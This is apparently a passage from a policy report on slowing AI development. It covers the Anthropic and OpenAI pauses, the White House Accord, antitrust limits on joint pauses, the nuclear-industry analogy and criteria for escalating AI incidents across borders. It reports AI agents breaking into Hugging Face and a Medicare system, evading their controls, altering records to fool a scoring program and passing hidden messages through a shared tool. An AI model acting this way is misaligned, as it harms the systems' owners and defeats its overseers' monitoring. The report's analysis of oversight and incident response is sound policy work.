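The main findings came from exploratory analysis, in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not committed in advance to testing. The clearest finding was that players tended to copy their opponents' choices. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A regression of the kind they had planned gave a weaker result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

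The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some situations, but whether this was statistically significant depended on which other variables the regression included. The analysis also cannot show that one player's move caused the next. Players faced a rival in every version, so the study had no group playing alone with which to measure how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

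A reckless player in the game endangered only their own winnings, whereas AI developers pass some of the danger on to others, which presumably gives them more reason to take risks. On the other hand, the players were competing for a small prize over a few rounds and had no regulators, customers or employees to consider.

The experiment is mildly encouraging for a developer considering a pause, because players tended to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe. But each player could see the other's last move, while a developer often can't tell how much computing power a rival is putting into research.

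### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development even if its rivals continued. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

This is roughly what Gan's model predicts. A company that keeps to the common rule's pace while others race would gain by speeding up again, so its promise to keep that pace is unlikely to last. Anthropic had also left room for such a change from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

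Dropping a promise also makes the next one less believable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them made trust and coordination between developers harder. A developer is more likely to join a slowdown if it trusts its rivals to keep to it.

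OpenAI held back alone in 2026, both in its summer pauses and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It did not wait for Anthropic, Google or anyone else to make a matching commitment.

Companies can slow down alone. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. Within months, OpenAI had slowed its own development without it, at least for a while.

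However, these pauses are weak evidence that a developer is willing to give up a lead for the common good. OpenAI had just broken into another company's servers, and its agents were still finding ways around its controls. It could have lost customers or been prosecuted after another accident, so pausing was partly in its own interest. Gan's model leaves out such consequences. Astra was also ready for release within weeks, and a delay that short does little to help safety research catch up.

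The training delay that Anthropic announced in November is a better test, because Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general releases so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic slowed down unilaterally, although it had decided nine months earlier that unilateral commitments made little sense.

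The new delay is a different kind of commitment because Anthropic can decide for itself when to end it. The old policy set out in advance when the company had to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the rules he wants in law, but he considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he told the UN Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

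Amodei also believes that a careful company can influence its rivals in ways Gan's model does not include. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

There is some support for this. In its review of the policy, Anthropic claimed to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks, and thezvi lists this among the policy's successes. But copying a framework is easier than copying a six-month delay. A rival might publish a framework to attract recruits and still not give up half its research.

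### Is the race a choice?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, speaking at the same Security Council meeting as Amodei, rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He said "They can" in response to the companies' public statements that they would slow down if they could, and he described the race as "not a law of nature" but the result of their own choices.

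Bengio (2026) made the argument again two weeks later in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the companies. He accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the need for profit and the race they believe they are in. He rejects the arguments that the United States must build self-improving AI before China, and that each American company must build it before the others because only it would use the technology morally.

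Those beliefs could make the race worse than Gan's model suggests. The prize in the model is commercial, and a company that cared only about money might settle for second place in a safe world. If its leaders think a rival's victory would be a disaster for humanity, they have another reason to hurry, and the company could act as if the prize were much larger. Persuading them otherwise would then slow the race without any new rule.

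The events of 2026 support Bengio on the narrower point. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down when they decided to, so a company that says it has no choice is exaggerating. It also has an interest in making that claim, because it excuses the company's own speed.

His point does less to show that one company leaving the race would achieve much. Each company in Gan's race is also free to choose a research share of 0.06%, but if only one does, it gives up most of its chance at the prize and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%.

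Bengio told the Council that companies could slow down but that "we shouldn't count on it", and he called for licensing and international agreements. Jasper Jackson similarly wrote in Transformer that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

Restraint by each additional company reduces the risk more than the last. In the simple calculation with three equal developers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 60% when the first removes its hazard, and to 37% when a second does the same. But the company still racing would then have almost no competition for the prize.

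## What developers can agree among themselves

A developer that does not want to slow down alone can try to reach an agreement with its rivals. The companies could warn each other about dangers, let outsiders inspect their work, or pause together. A warning has little downside for the sender, but an inspection exposes a company's secrets to outsiders, and a pause reduces its sales.

### Sharing information about dangers

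Suppose one developer discovers that its agents are leaving each other messages inside a software tool that many companies use. It has to warn its rivals, because nobody else knows. The rivals then search their own records and stop their agents from using the tool this way, keeping the details from criminals until then. Nobody punishes a rival that ignores the warning, but it might have the same accident. A developer that never shares anything might also stop receiving warnings from the others.

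The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists Amazon and Meta as members, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so it is hard to judge whether an urgent warning would reach every member in time.

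Companies can also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead considers the restriction to public models a possible weakness. The Hugging Face break-in suggests this weakness is serious, because an unreleased research model caused most of the damage.

### Letting outsiders inspect

On 12 September 2026, two months after the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a larger role for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

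Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

The evaluators would work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's investigators came to OpenAI only after the break-in. An embedded evaluator might have been there in May, when the first warning signs appeared.

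A company can start by inviting evaluators in, and its rivals can choose to do the same. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

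A company that refuses embedded evaluators loses little beyond some goodwill, so Amodei wants governments to make them compulsory. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time.

Who pays the evaluators can also affect their independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture has a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

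Inspection could still let outsiders check what a developer announces. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for its next model, and nobody outside will see training begin. The blog makes the same complaint about a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out, during which the company does not use a newly trained frontier model for research into making the next one more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of about 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

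An evaluator with real access could check both the start date and the research. Rivals have more reason to believe that evaluator than a press release, so inspection would probably have to come before any joint pause.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and audits:

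- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

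The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no requirement to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing either. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, receive a bad report anyway, and not fix the problem. The company would be breaking a promise made in front of the president, but no one could fine it, and the public might never find out.

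Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison seems generous, since an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the Accord's wording.

The Accord also leaves out some important companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not on Felstead's list of Forum members. A warning or new standard shared through one group could therefore miss some members of the other.

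### Pausing together

On 28 July, soon after the break-in, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). To have that option, companies would need to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, who checks it and when it ends.

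Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed such a procedure in 2023, which Felstead summarises. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

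| Version | Why the other companies pause | What happens to one that refuses | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself | Public criticism | Low, if there is really no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with each other | Rivals could sue, but a court might not enforce an illegal contract | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, who tells them when any model fails | It breaks its contract with the auditor | Uncertain |
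| Pausing requirement | The law obliges them to | Legal penalties | None for obeying the law |

Companies would also have to agree on what to slow down. OpenAI proposed one measure in November, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. It published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If every company published it, each could see roughly how fast the others were progressing. However, a company could hold its perplexity steady and still make its models more capable in later stages of training.

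Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested a weaker form of restraint when he endorsed Amodei's essay. Outlook India reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public release. Holding them back would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

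### Why a joint pause might be illegal

If the three leading developers agreed not to release a stronger model for six months, customers would have to make do with the old models, and none of the three would have to worry that another would win its customers with a better one. To a competition lawyer, this looks much like competitors agreeing to limit supply, as if three cement makers had agreed to close some of their kilns.

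Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering the companies' justification. Felstead thinks a contract to pause risks falling into this category. He is less worried about sharing incident reports or testing each other's models, provided companies do not also exchange release dates or pricing plans.

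An agreement among developers to pause might be unlawful even if a court judged it under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, and an industry cannot use it to argue that competition itself is dangerous. Developers proposing a pause would be making a rather similar argument.

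There are several proposals for reducing the legal risk:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees qualifying research ventures a rule-of-reason hearing and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review.
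- Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI, covering "information or assistance" that relates to the risks of frontier models. This would help with warnings but would not obviously cover a pause.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines. They withdrew their previous ones on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.
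- Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond, through its business review procedure.

The last two are quicker because they don't need Congress, but they offer less protection. A later administration could take a different position, and customers or rivals could still sue. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that the existing exemptions give only partial protection and that companies should involve the government. It also warns of problems beyond competition law, such as directors' duties to shareholders and the loss of trade secrets. Trump's signature on the Accord does not solve these problems, and Gan cites lawyers at Crowell & Moring who think that even the signatories' meetings to set standards may raise competition concerns.

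Competition law also has a legitimate purpose here. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to follow burdensome rules that newcomers cannot. This is a fair objection to expensive compulsory audits, but it applies less to a voluntary pause by the leading companies, which would give everyone else time to catch up. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But he accepts that his model, which has no prices or customers, cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

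### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and little harm resulted. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his colleagues to send new instructions to the other plants with the same design. The instructions did not reach Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

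American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. It collects reports of faults from every plant and passes the lessons to the others. It also organises peer reviews. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching the operators work, interviewing staff and comparing what they find with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to meet peers who know its grade.

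Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and its two top executives soon left. The episode, which Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 history of INPO, suggests that peer pressure worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would act.

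Insurance gave operators another reason to listen to INPO. The utilities' mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety, because they must all contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the affected plant's liability insurance will cover.

American plants became much more reliable over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO's peer reviews and the regulator had missed.

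After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It brought Soviet and Western plants into one system of incident reports and peer reviews in the last years of the Cold War, which shows that political rivals can cooperate on safety. But no worldwide regulator or single insurer backs WANO, so it has to rely more on persuasion. Its members did not agree to a review of every plant at least once every four years until after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

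### What AI developers lack

AI developers have already copied parts of INPO. The Forum passes on warnings, and the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet and set standards. Embedded evaluators could carry out inspections. The main thing missing is the pressure that made INPO's members take it seriously.

No American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can tell the company's board, but cannot report it to a regulator with the power to revoke a licence. After Three Mile Island, the Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for most of a year, so one company's accident delayed new reactors across the industry. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its work, but its rivals were free to continue theirs.

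Nuclear operators also risked less by helping each other. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio did not lose customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania to run its reactor better. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one who inspected the other's training methods would learn what the inspected company most wants to hide. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, but they have less experience of running such systems than a peer would. They also have no settled standard to inspect against, whereas nuclear engineers already knew a good deal about how to run a plant well.

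The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a much weaker precedent for a joint pause. Its members shared lessons and inspected each other, but they never agreed to shut down their reactors together because one had failed.

Developers could create some of the missing pressure without waiting for Congress. If the Accord's signatories formed a mutual insurer, it could require embedded evaluators, raise a member's premium after a bad report, and make all members share the cost of any member's accident. A company that refused to join would have to find insurance elsewhere, but that would matter only if its customers or the law required it to be insured.

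## Deciding which incidents need an international response

Developers can warn each other, but those warnings do not reach the governments whose hospitals or power stations might be affected next. After a serious AI incident, someone has to decide, often within days and with incomplete evidence, whether other countries need to know. Countries that hear too late cannot close the flaw in time or save the records that would explain what happened, but they will soon stop reading the warnings if they get one for every malfunction. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that complete improvisation would probably be too slow in an AI crisis, which is a good reason to settle the rules beforehand.

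### What companies must report now

Developers already have to report some incidents to the authorities. The main rules come from the EU, California and New York:

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
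| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| California's SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |

The EU's Code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the AI Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and that the developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption. However, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code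 of Practice* says the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers repair within an hour might therefore not count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone tampers with a model or steals its weights, and this leads to death or injury.
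- A catastrophic risk becomes reality. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", in the wording that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes.

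Summaries of this law do not always match its text. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage in the rule on loss of control, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Goodwin list only death or bodily injury. The Assembly's analysis counts the 15 days from the incident, but the California Legislature's text counts them from the incident's discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach.

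A report to California can be brief, giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The governor, the legislature and the federal government are among those who may see a report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A foreign government would probably have to rely on the US federal government to pass the warning on.

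California might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was hurt, so only the rule on deception could have applied, and whether it did is arguable because the agents had altered their records to mislead a scoring program rather than OpenAI's own monitors.

### Eight criteria for escalation

None of these rules settles when an incident should go beyond the home authorities. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed a set of questions for that decision. The researchers studied the EU and Californian rules, as well as rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, finance and cyber attacks, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria.

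An assessor works through the criteria in order until one produces an outcome. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert" means giving other countries information or help. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, though the developer or its government might still act.

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident the answer is. A confident "no" leads to discard, while a doubtful one keeps the case open as someone looks for more evidence.
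2. Is the AI system in scope? The EU AI Act leaves out military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation? It does if an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down. Nobody needs to have suffered harm yet.
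4. Is it part of a pattern? The assessor looks for related incidents in the past 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model. The window is 60 days for similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The assessor then adds up the harm from the related incidents.
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor considers ten categories, from physical injury to privacy, and grades each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 or 5 in any category means escalation.
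6. Does the response need other countries? Confirmed harm in two jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if another country has to help contain it or if nobody can reverse it. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, the assessor escalates, even if the incident has stopped spreading.
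8. Was it a serious near miss? The assessor sends an alert if the harm would have reached a 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise the case ends in discard.

Permanent damage is especially hard to judge early. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society. At each stage, the assessor estimates D, the fraction of the change that nobody can undo. If an agent leaks a hospital's patient records, for example, the hospital might stop the leak within an hour and restore its servers within a week, but it can never make the records private again. The first decision uses the highest D that the early evidence allows, because an assessor who downgrades a case too soon may lose the chance to respond.

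The criteria leave out intent because an assessor can rarely determine it in the first days. The international health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
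| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity of 4 |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss, because security researchers found the flaw first |
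| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, including reported deaths | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Other agents could do the same on a larger scale |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military system |
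| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news and videos | Escalate | Combined severity of 4 to 5 |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity of 4 to 5 |

The test can expose decisions that look wrong, but it does not measure accuracy. Gomez and colleagues chose cases that would strain the criteria, then graded them themselves, with no agreed answers to compare against. The last case in the table is also part of the one before it, so the five escalations overlap.

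I think it was wrong to discard the ricin case. Police had seized precursor chemicals and found evidence that someone had scouted targets. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. But nobody had ruled it out, and under the first criterion a case should stay open if the answer is a doubtful "no". If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot helped with production, the same plot would have needed immediate escalation. OpenAI would have held any ChatGPT history in another country, so India might have needed international help to find out whether the case needed an international response. Gomez and colleagues wonder whether such cases should have a "hold for investigation" status.

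The military case contradicts the framework more directly, because Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions but then exclude this case for being military, even though they rate it the most severe in the set. They suggest referring such cases elsewhere or at least recording them. Excluding the case may be realistic, because a government at war is unlikely to open its targeting system to a civilian assessor.

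The school shooting is harder to classify. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations, but the company decided they did not meet its threshold for telling the police. A chatbot that only received the messages did not cause the attack, so the rules exclude the incident. But the warning would have had to go from an American company to the Canadian police, and a framework for sharing warnings across borders should arguably cover that.

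The severity grades also worked badly for psychological harm and fake images. The scale suits deaths and financial losses better than distress or humiliation, and it grades an image of a child the same as one of an adult. Grok's images reached only a 3, and the case escalated because the harm had spread to so many countries. But escalation would not have guaranteed a good response. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls Grok "an easy case" because child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere, yet says the global response failed.

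### Why reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults that cause rules to miss incidents, one of which is waiting for confirmed harm. If a thief copies the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may know on the first day, but SB 53's rule on stolen weights does not require a report until somebody dies or is injured. That might happen months later in a country where no doctor connects the illness with an AI model. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate an incident before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely, and nobody can observe both the model and its victims.

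Rules that assess incidents one at a time can miss harm that builds up. One fake image might rate a 2 or 3, and an assessor who rates each image separately will never escalate, even if users make thousands an hour. Under EU financial rules, banks already have to add up related computer failures over six months. Gomez and colleagues propose windows of 30 to 90 days, which may be too short. Analysts connected the Russian operations months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window. The analysts worked for intelligence agencies, news organizations and media auditors, so even a complete exchange of records between AI developers would not have revealed the connection.

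Some legal thresholds are also hard to test quickly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". An on-call engineer cannot work out on the spot which laws those are and whether a model has caused a breach. The European Commission (2025) also noted in draft guidance that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". China uses a different scale, with four levels of severity, so the same incident could receive different grades in the EU and China. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for thresholds that are hard to test, but exact numbers can also leave gaps. An accident that killed exactly 50 people would fall just short of California's catastrophic threshold, though another part of the law might cover it.

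The remaining fault is treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused these risk factors. But if ChatGPT does contribute to them, it does so in many countries every week, and an assessor following the cross-border rule would escalate every week.

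Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking, where regulators expect some fraud and respond when losses rise above an agreed level. A steady rate of 0.07% would then cause no new escalation, but a jump to 0.14% might. Nobody has agreed on such a level for AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so each company in effect chooses how much harm counts as normal.

### Applying the criteria to Hugging Face

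Gomez and colleagues published their criteria in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This section applies those criteria independently, and Gomez and colleagues might answer some questions differently.

On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the break-in. AI had clearly caused the incident, and the system was in scope. The agents had not helped anyone make a weapon, and there was no sign at that point that anyone had taken the model's weights.

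It is less clear whether OpenAI had control. The company could switch off its own servers, but it needed nine more days to find every version of the model still in use. On a strict reading of the question, OpenAI had not yet confirmed that it could shut the system down, so the assessor should escalate immediately. Gomez and colleagues seem to read the question more loosely. In the case of the agent that attacked a software maintainer, they judged that the developer could still intervene and did not escalate, even though nobody had identified the operator or the model. By that standard, the assessor would move on to the next question.

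OpenAI's staff had found agents in control of an internal service only two weeks before the break-in, so the break-in was part of a pattern. Even together, the harm from the two incidents probably rates a 2 or 3, because Hugging Face recovered within days and the agents apparently reached little customer content.

If all the confirmed harm was in the United States, where both companies have their headquarters, the outcome would be an alert. The attack had stopped by 20 July, and the permanent damage was small, mainly some private data that strangers might have downloaded, with no obvious consequences for other countries. The alert would be based on the question about near misses. Agents with administrator-level control could have destroyed data that many companies rely on, and other developers' agents have also found unauthorised ways to communicate.

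Reporting a near miss would be useful because other governments could then ask their own developers to search for the same behaviour. But Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI law that requires a developer to report a near miss as such. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

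The outcome could have changed on 11 August, when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. In both cases agents had broken into someone else's system to complete a task, and the two attacks began 23 days apart. If the assessor treated them as one pattern, it would have confirmed harm in both the United States and Australia, so the incidents would be escalated.

Suppose instead that the July attack had also disabled the appointment system of a hospital in Portugal for an afternoon. The attack would then have caused harm in two countries on 20 July, and the assessor would have escalated at once. Even such a short outage would have counted, because the cross-border rule has no minimum severity.

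If the hospital had lost its emergency department for several days and patients had died, the severity grade alone would have been enough to justify an international response. The reporting deadlines would also have changed. OpenAI might have had two days to tell the EU AI Office, depending on whether the disruption counted as irreversible. If it discovered that patients were in imminent danger, it might also have had 24 hours to tell an authority under Californian law.

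### False alarms and missed warnings

Mobilising several governments over one afternoon of lost appointments would look like a false alarm. Whether it is worth risking one depends on the cost of a needless warning, F, the cost of missing a real emergency, M, and the probability that the incident is real, p. On average, warning is cheaper than staying silent if:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an emergency does 99 times as much harm as a needless warning, a government should warn others when there is more than a 1% chance that the incident is serious. For a possible pandemic, the harm from missing it could be much larger.

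But F can also grow. People who have received 20 false alarms may ignore the 21st alarm, and a government that publicly blames a rival for an accident could start a separate crisis. The forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that when an incident may have a foreign connection, governments use an existing technical channel before publicly attributing it to anyone. A private message between engineers is much easier to withdraw than an accusation.

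Asking for less in the first report also keeps F low. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a cybersecurity bill under which organisations report in two stages, starting with a "light-touch notification" to their regulator. A British health-service rule, which the Thirlwall Inquiry published as evidence, goes further by requiring staff to treat a possible serious incident as serious until evidence shows otherwise. They can downgrade it later.

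Companies may still hesitate to send an early warning that others could use against them. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice.

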